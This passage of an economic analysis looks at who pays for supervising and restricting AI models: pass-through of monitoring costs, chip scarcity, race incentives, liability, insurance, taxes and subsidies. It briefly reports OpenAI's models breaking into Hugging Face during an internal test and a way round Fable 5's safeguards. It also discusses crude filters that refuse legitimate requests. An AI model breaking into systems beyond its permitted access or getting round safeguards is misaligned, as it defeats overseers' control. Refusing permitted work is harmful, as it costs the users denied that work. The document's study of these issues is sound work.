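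In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman proved a general result of this kind for climate change, known as the dismal theorem. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains, he asked how much people should give up today to have a little more in a future that might be disastrous. If extreme outcomes are likely enough, the amount has no limit unless the analyst sets a floor below which future consumption can't fall, and the choice of floor then largely determines the result. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), written about pandemics, goes further, concluding that traditional cost-benefit analysis fails where averages are unreliable.

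When expected harm is very large, the policies' own costs matter little, and the better policy is the one that prevents more harm. This may be supervision, because a restriction that drives users to an unsupervised model may prevent less harm than a good monitor would. Even a huge potential harm doesn't justify every precaution. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth its cost on its own. Averting one leaves less money for averting the others, so it is a mistake to judge such large measures separately.

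### Irreversible harms

The comparison of yearly totals leaves out the value of being able to change course, which economists call option value. A developer can lift a restriction next year, but it can't recall a model whose parameters it has published. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies option value to firms deciding when to adopt AI. A firm should generally demand more than a positive expected return before making an investment it can't undo, because waiting lets it see how things turn out.

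Suppose publishing a model would bring $1 billion a year in benefits for ten years, with a 10 percent chance that it also causes $8 billion a year in harm. Publishing now has an expected value of $200 million a year, or $2 billion over the ten years. If waiting a year would reveal whether the model is harmful, the developer could publish it only if it is safe, and the expected value would be $8.1 billion (a 90 percent chance of nine years of benefits).

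Now suppose the developer sells access instead and can withdraw the model after a year if it proves harmful. Selling now is then worth $8.3 billion, slightly more than waiting. The yearly totals therefore leave out the value of keeping a model under the developer's control. That value counts in favour of supervision as well as restriction, although withdrawing the model can't undo a harm such as a stolen database.

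The gain from waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If nobody knows more after a year, the developer who waited to publish has lost $200 million and faces the same decision.

### Waiting to learn

Economists disagree about whether to wait before deploying a technology mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn only as time passes, however widely the technology is used. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. They also assume that some sectors can't stop using the technology after a disaster, and that damage grows with the technology's abilities. Their planner is risk-neutral.

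On these assumptions, adoption should start slowly and speed up later. In the numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. A more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly because it would do more damage in a disaster, and because faster growth reduces the long-run loss from a short delay.

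These long delays illustrate the theory and aren't a forecast for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their inputs are very uncertain and that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse. Effective supervision can therefore replace some of the delay.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model in which harm comes to light only through use, and the more people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm. If they can stop using AI once they discover harm, society should adopt it quickly, even at an expected loss in the first period, because the knowledge is worth more than the loss. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the summary by the journal that published the paper, *Economic Policy*, lists misinformation,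 disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

If use is irreversible, the answer depends on how likely the planner initially thinks harm is. Suppose AI is worth 1 per period, would do 5 in damage if harmful, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. With a 15 percent chance of harm, a planner who expects to learn nothing would adopt fully, but one who can learn from use would start at about 73 percent adoption to limit use that can't be undone. With a 21 percent chance, a planner who expects to learn nothing would not adopt at all, but one who can learn would start at about 47 percent to find out whether AI is harmful. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an opinion piece, Gans argues for small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

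Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They assume that a developer can scale a technology up but never back down, and knows at least as much about it as the regulator does. They also assume that the developer is more willing to take risks, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. In each period, the regulator limits the scale to what it would choose if it ran the developer itself, and it revises future limits as evidence arrives.

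They prove that this limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever private information the developer has and however much it likes risk. If the developer's own evidence looks bad, it may go slower than the limit allows, and society does at least as well as it would at the limit. When there are finitely many possible scales, the limit is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The result requires a regulator that can observe the technology's scale and enforce the limit. They leave open where the limit should be and who should set it.

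The June 2026 version of the paper says that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments "seems premature", since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the next month.

That break-in happened during an internal test, so testing before release is not always safe. Other internal tests have worked as intended, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. Some problems have emerged only around a release, such as the way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that led to its suspension.

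Limited release to vetted customers shows how a model behaves in real work, so it can reveal misbehaviour, but it reveals little about criminal use because the vetting is meant to keep criminals out. Wider release reveals more about misuse only if someone is looking for it. A developer that keeps no records and runs no monitors can sell a model to millions of people and learn little about how criminals use it. One benefit of supervision is therefore the evidence it provides for deciding whether to restrict the next model.

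## Who pays when no rule assigns the cost?

A developer can try to pass on the cost of supervision by raising prices or tightening usage limits, and its customers can do the same to their own customers. When no law or contract assigns the cost, how it is split depends mostly on how easily each party can buy, sell or do something else instead.

### The pass-through formula

Economists measure this ease with elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when sellers receive 1 percent more per unit.

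Suppose supervision adds a cost t to every unit sold in a competitive market where the price was p, and the price rises by Δp. Purchases fall by D × Δp/p, where D is the elasticity of demand. Sellers now receive t − Δp less per unit after paying for supervision, so output falls by S × (t − Δp)/p, where S is the elasticity of supply. The market settles where the two falls are equal, which gives

buyers' share of the cost = Δp / t = S / (S + D).

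With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 1, buyers bear two thirds of an added cost. If monitoring adds $3 to the cost of providing a service that sold for $100, the price rises to $102 and sellers absorb the other $1.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Demirer and colleagues that the short-run elasticity of demand for language-model tokens is just above 1. A single developer usually faces a higher elasticity than the whole market, because its customers can move to a rival as well as use less AI. At an elasticity of 10, buyers would bear only a sixth of the cost. Customers therefore pay a larger share of a cost when every developer faces it than when one developer takes it on alone.

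The two-thirds figure is only a starting point, because the formula assumes many sellers, none of which can set the price, and only a few companies sell the most capable models. A monopolist with a constant cost per unit passes on half of a cost increase if its demand curve is a straight line, and 150 percent if demand has a constant price elasticity of 3.

The formula also covers only costs that grow with sales, such as monitoring customers' agents. Monitoring a training run is a fixed cost, and a seller that already charges its most profitable price has no reason to change that price when a fixed cost rises. Fixed costs can still raise prices later by keeping competitors out. A $200 million monitoring programme would cost 0.6 percent of revenue for a developer with $33 billion in sales, but 20 percent for one with $1 billion.

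### When chips are scarce

In a shortage, monitoring reduces output as well as costing money, which changes who pays. If the number of chips is fixed, the supply elasticity is zero, and sellers would bear all of a monetary cost such as a fee per token. They would serve as many customers as before at the same price. If monitoring uses some of the chips, sellers have less to sell and the price rises for customers.

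If monitoring adds 5 percent to the computing each request needs, a fixed stock of chips can serve 4.8 percent fewer requests. The table shows the effect at different demand elasticities.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in price | Change in sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10.3% | +5.0% |
| 1 | +5.0% | 0 |
| 2 | +2.5% | −2.4% |
| 10 | +0.5% | −4.3% |

At an elasticity of 1, customers pay the same total for 4.8 percent less service, so sellers lose no revenue. Below 1, sellers' revenue rises. The last row is closer to the case of the only developer that monitors, which loses nearly all the revenue those chips would have earned.

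Scarce computing capacity can be expensive, as Anthropic's accounts show. The company buys most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead and rents more at short notice when demand exceeds that supply, Tom's Hardware reported. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which costs significantly more than its long-term contracts, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

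Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, so short-term rentals made up about half. A developer in this position should value monitoring at the short-term price, since less monitoring would let it rent fewer chips at that price. If short-term computing costs 50 percent more than long-term, the developer should count a monitor that uses $100 million of long-term capacity as costing $150 million. The extra $50 million goes to whoever owns the spare chips, so a shortage shifts money from developers and their customers to chip owners.

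Developers can also give customers less usage for the same price. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* reported that subscribers began reaching their usage limits up to 40 percent faster on one model after OpenAI corrected a billing mistake, so the same subscription bought up to about 29 percent less work. The change had nothing to do with safety, but a developer could pass on monitoring costs in the same way. Subscribers already complain that they can't tell how much use they are paying for.

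### Overhead against Anthropic's margins

Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which leaves out share-based pay and some other items, was $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, or 10 percent of revenue (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The table compares this income with what extra monitoring would have cost, based on Anthropic's spending of $2.38 billion on serving customers and $8.95 billion on all computing.

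| Extra monitoring overhead | Cost if it covered only serving, as a share of revenue | Cost if it covered all computing, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 11.0% |

A 20 percent overhead on serving alone would have cost about $480 million, less than a third of adjusted operating income. The same overhead on all computing would have cost $1.8 billion and eliminated that income. In the third quarter, the same overhead on all computing would have cost about $2.0 billion, when adjusted operating income was roughly $2.5 billion.

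The bottom-right figure is an extreme case, since OpenAI's 20 percent estimate applies only to the inference it monitors. Anthropic's existing checks are already in its costs, so the table shows only the effect of additional monitoring. Anthropic could probably afford to monitor its customers heavily, but monitoring all its research and training as heavily would be much harder to afford.

Anthropic would have to charge about 3 percent more to recover a 20 percent overhead on serving, if customers kept buying as much. Customers might not notice the increase because AI prices are falling so fast. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cited an index of token prices that fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September. With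 cuts that large, a developer could pass on the whole cost of monitoring by cutting prices slightly less than it otherwise would have.

### OpenAI's pledge not to charge

OpenAI's August 2026 pledge not to charge customers for its expanded monitoring was plausible at the time. The Next Web reported that a spokesperson had told The Register the cost reflected internal research. The cost did not grow with sales because the monitoring covered only training, evaluation and an unreleased model. OpenAI also had a competitive reason not to raise prices, since Anthropic was saying that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary.

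The pledge may not last, partly because by November the monitoring also covered most external deployment, and the cost of checking customers' work grows with every sale. OpenAI also has less room to absorb costs than Anthropic. It has said it does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, and it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure while preparing to sell shares to the public. If OpenAI is short of chips, monitoring may also reduce the capacity it can sell, and customers could face higher prices or tighter limits even if it never adds a charge for safety.

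Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise, because OpenAI hasn't published enough for them to work out what it would have charged without the monitoring.

### Investors, customers and outsiders

Investors bear most of the costs a developer can't pass on. Anthropic can't easily push these costs back onto its suppliers, because about 70 percent of its large computing contracts by value are non-cancellable, according to Tully. The loss falls mainly on whoever owns the shares when the market learns of the cost. Later buyers avoid most of it because they pay less for the shares. Employees paid partly in shares lose too.

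Paying customers don't share the cost equally. Muppidi and Hirsch reported in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided about 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. A customer that spends over a billion dollars a year can demand a discount that a small firm paying the list price can't. Users of free services pay nothing, so a developer can pass costs on to them only through tighter limits, advertising or weaker models.

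Firms that build products on a model may also pass on part of the cost. If a developer passes on two thirds of the cost to a software company, and the company passes on two thirds of that to its users, the users bear 44 percent, the company 22 percent and the developer 33 percent. But firms use less AI when it costs too much. ITPro reported that Uber introduced spending caps after using up its annual AI budget in four months, and that Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks. The more readily firms like these cut back, the less of the cost a developer can pass on.

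When a filter refuses a legitimate request, the user bears a cost that barely affects the developer unless the user leaves. This gives developers a reason to choose crude filters. Suppose a crude filter costs $10 million a year and its wrongful refusals cause $50 million in losses, including $5 million in lost profit for the developer. A better filter costs $30 million and causes $15 million in losses, including $1.5 million for the developer. The better filter reduces the total cost from $60 million to $45 million but raises the developer's cost from $15 million to $31.5 million, so the developer prefers the crude one.

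Outsiders bear the harm that supervision fails to prevent, unless they can recover their losses from someone. Their share of the total cost can be the largest. In the earlier invented comparison of supervision and restriction, supervision cost $190 million a year and left $1.5 billion of harm. If all that harm fell on outsiders, they would bear nearly eight times as much as the developer and its customers combined.

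### Why a developer may spend too little

Suppose an extra $100 million of monitoring would prevent $300 million of harm, but the developer would bear only a fifth of that harm, through lost customers or legal claims. The monitoring is worth $300 million to society but only $60 million to the developer, so a developer that looks only at profit won't pay for it.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year, and proper supervision costs each $1 billion. If only one developer pays for it, that developer also loses $0.5 billion of profit to its rival, because its product is slower or refuses more. Each developer that doesn't pay causes incidents that cost each developer $0.8 billion, because the public loses trust in the whole industry. The table shows one developer's annual profit in billions of dollars.

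| | Rival supervises | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer supervises | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Developer does not | 9.7 | 8.4 |

The developer earns $0.7 billion more by not supervising, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither supervises, and each earns $8.4 billion instead of the $9 billion each would earn if both did. Outsiders are also harmed.

Economists have modeled such races. Gan describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which competing firms, or a planner acting for society, choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. In other models that Gan lists, racing developers split the computing they buy between safety and performance. These models can show why firms might neglect safety, but not how much they neglect it in practice.

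Developers' own statements suggest they feel the pressure. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own and expected to lose to rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its research. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom said the length of OpenAI's August slowdown would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify, according to The Next Web.

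Spending figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research computing for safety in one week of 2026, according to figures Gan cites. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The two shares measure different things, and nobody has established the right share.

Reputation limits underspending when people can trace a harm to the developer that caused it. In the example, suppose a careless developer bore the whole $1.6 billion cost of its incidents and its rival bore none. A developer would then earn more by supervising, whatever its rival did. It would earn $9.0 billion instead of $8.9 billion if the rival supervised, and $8.5 billion instead of $8.4 billion if the rival did not. The Hugging Face break-in was traceable, and OpenAI responded by spending heavily on monitoring. Phishing messages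 written with a chatbot usually can't be traced, so reputation does much less to prevent that kind of harm.

Business customers also give AI developers some financial reason to prevent safety failures. Anthropic's five largest customers each provided an average of about $1.7 billion in revenue over nine months, so losing one after a security failure would be expensive. But customers mainly care about harm to themselves, and they can leave over high prices or false alarms just as easily as over poor safety.

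Investors could push Anthropic toward safety or away from it. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that analysts might see the company as slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger product, but that a high valuation would be a sign that the market rewards safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders keep substantial control through a special class of shares. They could therefore accept lower profits than other investors would like, but nothing obliges them to spend the forgone profit on supervision.

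### Should customers or capability research give up the chips?

A developer that wants more computing for safety must take it from either serving customers or developing more capable models. Gan's working paper, dated November 2026, compares the two sources. It covers safety research as well as supervision of models in use. It doesn't include prices, so the burden on customers is getting less service or getting better models later.

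In Gan's starting scenario, a single developer uses 50 percent of its computing for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its models advance in 18 months from automating coding to outperforming top human experts at everything. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, as in Gan's earlier paper on risk ceilings. A regulator wants to reduce that risk as far as possible without taking away more than 11.5 percent of the service customers would otherwise have received over the 18 months.

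If customers give up the chips, capability advances on schedule. Customers' share of computing falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of computing, so customers who keep 78 percent of their chips get about 88.5 percent of the value. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 58 percent, or to about 51 percent if the developer does most of the safety work early. Early work protects against more of the danger still to come, and it takes chips from customers when models are weaker and each chip is worth less to them.

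If the chips come from capability research, each percentage point of computing moved to safety delays the final model by about 0.11 months, or three days. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to the danger at each level for longer. On balance, a point taken from research cuts the cumulative risk by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

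Customers also lose from the delay because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes. How much they lose depends on whether those chips can serve them. Gan considers one case in which all of the chips can, which raises customers' share of computing to 95 percent, and another in which none can, which leaves it at 45 percent. The table shows the effect of moving a small amount of computing into safety, relative to taking it from customers.

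| Source of the chips | Service customers lose | Risk reduced | Risk reduced per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Research, if all its chips can later serve customers | 1.68 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Research, if none can | 0.94 | 1.25 | 1.33 |

Taking chips from customers and taking them from research are equally good when customers end up with 63.5 percent of computing after the final model is complete, a share Gan calls the funding threshold. If customers would end up with more, it is better to take the chips from them, and if less, some should come from research too.

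The threshold is sensitive to several assumptions. If research starts with more than 64 percent of computing, taking a point from it causes little delay, so research is the better source however many chips customers could use later. The same is true if nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing, because slower progress then gives all that learning more time, while extra safety chips add little. If the regulator lets customers lose 34.5 percent of their service instead of 11.5 percent, the threshold rises to 106.5 percent, which can't be exceeded, so research should contribute. Changing the length of the 18-month period barely affects the threshold.

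The assumption about how customers value service matters even more. Gan's square root corresponds to a demand elasticity of 2. If value rises only with the fourth root of computing, each chip taken from customers hurts them more, and the threshold is 240 percent. A short-run elasticity just above 1 implies an even flatter curve and puts the threshold in the tens of thousands of percent. On that evidence, research should clearly contribute, but customers may respond more to price in the long run, which would lower the threshold.

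Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere. That is above the 64 percent at which research becomes the better source, but it includes free users, some safety work and Anthropic's own use of Claude, so the true research share may be lower. In 2025 the equivalent figure was 62 percent, just below the threshold. OpenAI's estimated share fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025.

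Gan's results, like those of the earlier paper, follow from assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model assumes the 50/5/45 split and a regulator that can see and enforce how a developer uses its chips, and it leaves out rival developers. Gan, the sole author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, then checked the results. The comparison is most useful for identifying what to measure, especially how much of a developer's computing goes to capability research and how quickly customers lose value when they get less service. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

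## How can regulation move the cost from one party to another?

A regulator can choose who is billed for a safety measure, but price changes may then shift the cost to someone else. In the earlier example of a competitive market, monitoring added $3 to the cost of a service that sold for $100, and the price rose to $102. If customers were billed for the monitoring instead, the price would fall to $99. Customers would still pay $102 in total, and sellers would still keep $99.

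Moving liability between firms that trade with each other may not change who bears the cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. In this model, if a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability for accidents to the provider, the provider recovers the cost through higher access fees, and everyone's profits and safety spending stay the same.

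Regulation has a larger effect when the loss falls on someone outside the market. If thieves use a chatbot to rob a hospital that has no contract with the developer, no price adjusts to compensate the hospital. A law that makes the developer pay for the theft moves the loss to the developer, which then passes part of it on to its customers. Regulation can also reduce the total cost by placing liability on someone who will prevent the harm instead of paying for it.

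### Putting the cost on the cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This usually means putting the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply.

Suppose thieves use stolen customer accounts to turn an AI model against hospitals, causing $10 million of harm a year. The developer could detect the stolen accounts for $2 million, customers could secure their accounts for $5 million, and the hospitals could protect themselves for $30 million. If the law leaves the loss with the hospitals, they will put up with the thefts because protecting themselves would cost three times as much. If the law puts the loss on customers, they will secure their accounts or pay the developer between $2 million and $5 million to detect the stolen ones. If the law puts the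 loss on the developer, it will spend the $2 million.

Customers can negotiate with the developer over who bears the cost because they already have a contract. Thousands of hospitals with no contract would first have to agree among themselves on who pays, so the law's choice of who bears the cost matters most for outsiders like them.

Sometimes the company using an AI system can prevent a loss more cheaply than the developer can. A company that connects an AI agent to its payment system can cap the size of payments in an afternoon, while the developer may not know the payment system exists. Often both can take cheap precautions, and a law that puts the whole loss on one removes the other's reason to take them.

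### Required safeguards and required outcomes

A law that requires specific safeguards, such as a filter on every request, raises costs for every developer at once, so customers pay a larger share of the cost than when one developer adds the safeguards alone. Developers may welcome such a law. In the earlier example of two competing developers, each earned more when both supervised than when neither did, so a rule that requires both to supervise makes each better off.

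Rules that require specific safeguards reward developers for installing what is on the list, and the list goes out of date. If a 2025 rule had required Anthropic to keep using the first version of its classifiers on all its traffic, the company would have missed later computing savings worth about $540 million in the first half of 2026.

If a regulator requires an outcome, such as blocking 95 percent of a set of test attacks, developers can choose the method and have a reason to find a cheaper one. But they will optimize for the test attacks, which may differ from real ones. If the rule counts only harmful requests that get through, developers can also pass by refusing more legitimate requests, which shifts the burden to users. A limit on wrongful refusals would prevent that.

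Rare failures are harder to regulate by outcome. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts with no successes. No test can show that a disaster that might happen once in a century has become half as likely.

A regulator can instead set broad duties and judge whether each developer's approach meets them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator of this kind for the most advanced AI development in the UK. Such a regulator could keep up with new methods, but it would need staff who understand them, and developers would be less certain what they must do to comply.

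### Audits and identity checks

An audit checks whether a developer does what it promised or what the law requires. The developer usually pays the auditor, and because most of the cost doesn't grow with sales, it falls mainly on the developer's owners at first. Audits give developers a reason to keep records and make other rules enforceable. If skipping monitoring saves a developer $150 million and the regulator has a one-in-three chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $450 million to deter the developer. If audits raise that chance to nine in ten, a fine of about $170 million is enough.

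Audits fail when the auditor depends on the developer for fees or access, because an auditor who expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

Developers pay for identity checks, but honest users bear most of the cost. Suppose 10 million users each spend five minutes on a check, and their time is worth $20 an hour. At $1 per check, the developer pays $10 million, while users lose about $17 million in time. If another 2 percent can't or won't complete the check, and each loses $100 of value a year, users lose a further $20 million a year. The checks discourage casual misuse by making users easier to trace, but a determined criminal can buy a stolen identity or use a model that doesn't require a check. Identity checks can also make later restrictions cheaper, as became clear in June 2026, when Anthropic had no nationality check.

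### Liability and its limits

Liability moves the cost of a harm, after it has happened, to whoever a court holds responsible. Under strict liability, the injurer pays even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Either way, the threat of paying gives potential injurers a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of.

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage that people running a risky activity often know more than a regulator about its dangers and how to reduce them. Courts also incur costs only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to check everyone. Regulation has the advantage when injurers may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause or may escape being sued. Shavell concluded that a combination is usually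 best. All four considerations apply to AI to some degree, since developers know their models best, but the worst harms could exceed their assets and many smaller ones are hard to trace.

Suppose a small developer has $50 million in assets, and its model has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $2 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $10 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can lose no more than its $50 million. The safeguard would reduce its expected payments only from $500,000 to $250,000 a year, so the developer won't buy it.

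Under strict liability, only a developer with more than $1 billion to lose would buy the safeguard. Under negligence, a developer with more than $500 million to lose would buy it if courts treated it as reasonable care, because buying it would remove the developer's liability. Developers below those levels are judgment-proof, so liability gives them too little reason to be careful. They can also undercut larger rivals that pay for the safeguard, so liability alone may shift business to the firms least able to compensate victims.

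In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for harms from advanced AI, and for punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. The punitive damages would charge the developer for the risk of disaster while it can still pay. Suppose a type of failure causes 100 minor incidents for every $100 billion disaster. If courts add $1 billion to the damages for each minor incident, the developer faces the full expected cost of the disasters.

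Courts would have to guess the ratio of minor incidents to disasters, because nobody has observed it. A $1 billion award could itself bankrupt a small developer, and some disasters may happen without any minor incidents first.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a narrower proposal, that developers' liability be strict, limited and exclusive for a small set of catastrophic accidents. Capping the liability makes the risk easier to insure, but victims or taxpayers bear any harm above the cap. Because only the developer is liable, its suppliers and customers don't need to insure against the same accident.

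*Operational Agency* (2026) acknowledges the usual objection to more liability, that it will discourage innovation. The objection is strongest where a model benefits outsiders. For example, a developer that must pay for break-ins but earns nothing when its model finds flaws in Firefox will restrict security work too much. The objection is weaker for harm that comes with ordinary sales, because the developer can raise its price to cover the damages. If customers won't pay that price and outsiders gain nothing, the product was probably not worth the harm.

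### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance makes judgment-proof developers face the cost of the harm they risk. If the small developer in the example has to buy $2 billion of cover, an insurer that prices only the expected loss will charge $20 million a year. Spending $5 million on the safeguard cuts the premium to $10 million, which saves the developer $10 million. The developer has to earn at least $15 million a year to cover the safeguard and premium, and it will close if customers won't pay enough. Customers and owners therefore bear a cost that victims would otherwise have borne.

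Insurance gives AI developers a reason to be careful only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. *Operational Agency* predicts that AI insurance will follow the history of insurance against hacking, which began with broad, expensive policies and moved to specialised ones that require and reward particular security measures. To offer such policies for AI, insurers need to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are, and they have few AI claims to learn from. An insurer that charges every developer the same premium gives none of them a reason to improve, and may weaken the reason they had. Existing policies may already do this, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that insurance brokers generally expect current policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far.

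A disaster could cost more than insurers can pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that leading developers set up a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders, as the nuclear industry did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Members would have a reason to check on each other, because if five of them share losses equally, a $1 billion accident at one costs each of the others $200 million. But members may not want to show their safeguards to competitors, and a flaw common to all their models could cause losses at every member at once.

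The same paper proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but let the insurer keep their money if a specified disaster happens. Financial markets can absorb far larger losses than the insurance industry can. If the harm would bankrupt the responsible developer, the paper suggests spreading the cost that developer can't cover across the whole AI industry. Developers that did nothing wrong would then pay part of the victims' compensation.

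### Taxes on risky activity and on computing

A tax on a risky activity should ideally equal the harm the activity is expected to do to outsiders. If each dollar spent on a risky use of AI causes 5 cents of expected harm, the tax would be 5 cents. Developers pay the tax, and customers share it through higher prices. The tax encourages lower use, but it encourages safer use only if the rate depends on safeguards. Suppose monitoring halves the harm and costs 1 cent per dollar spent. Under a flat tax, a developer gains nothing by monitoring. If the tax falls to 2.5 cents for monitored use, the developer saves 1.5 cents. Setting these rates requires estimates of the harm and of how much safeguards prevent, which nobody yet has. The tax also compensates victims only if the government passes the money on to them.

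Computing is much easier to measure than harm, but a tax on computing would fall on monitoring as well as on the work being monitored. Exempting safety computing would encourage developers to relabel other work as safety work. In a chip shortage, chip owners would bear most of the tax. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, a commentary from a group that favours free markets, objects that the tax would raise the cost of every productive use of computing. It quotes a Brookings study that compares such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

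Even its effect on safety is uncertain. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race between developers that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and safety work lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt every developer. They write the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster as

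s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ), with p = B × Xₚ^β,

where Xₛ and Xₚ are the computing spent on safety and performance, p is performance, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

When developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of computing, so that α/β is 1, and a tax makes every developer halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19 percent, because weaker models are easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 16 percent, because the loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of weaker models. A regulator would therefore need to know θ to tell whether the tax helps.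 Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many input values but don't claim to have proved them.

### Subsidies and public computing

A subsidy for safety moves the cost to taxpayers. In an abstract on TaxProf Blog (*Eyal & Arbel*, 2025), the law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel argue that because investment in safety is tiny compared with investment in capabilities, tax policy could be used to encourage safer systems. Unlike fines, subsidies don't drive developers out of the market.

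The main weakness of government subsidies for safety work is that they can pay for work a developer would have done anyway. Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 million on computing for safety work, and the government gives it $60 million of chip time for that work. The developer can cut its own spending to $40 million, do all the safety work it planned, and use the $60 million it saved for capability research. The government could prevent this by paying only for spending above the previous year's level, though a developer could then spend less one year to collect more the next.

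Cheaper computing that a developer can use for anything may make a race more dangerous. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a small subsidy to one developer often lowers safety, partly because its rivals cut corners to keep up. A very large subsidy has the opposite effect because rivals can no longer compete. The subsidised developer can then concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. This holds only if the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that values faster progress for its own sake might spend the subsidy on speed. Subsidising the more cautious developer isn't reliable either, since a modest subsidy often reduces safety when that developer is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals.

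Subsidies can also benefit companies they weren't meant for. Beijing's city government sets aside 100 million yuan a year for firms that offer large AI models, covering up to 30 percent of their computing costs. Shenzhen sets aside 500 million yuan and covers up to 50 percent. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies such subsidies using an economic model with one provider and two competing firms. The firms pay the provider to retrain its AI model on their own data, then pay again each time their customers use it.

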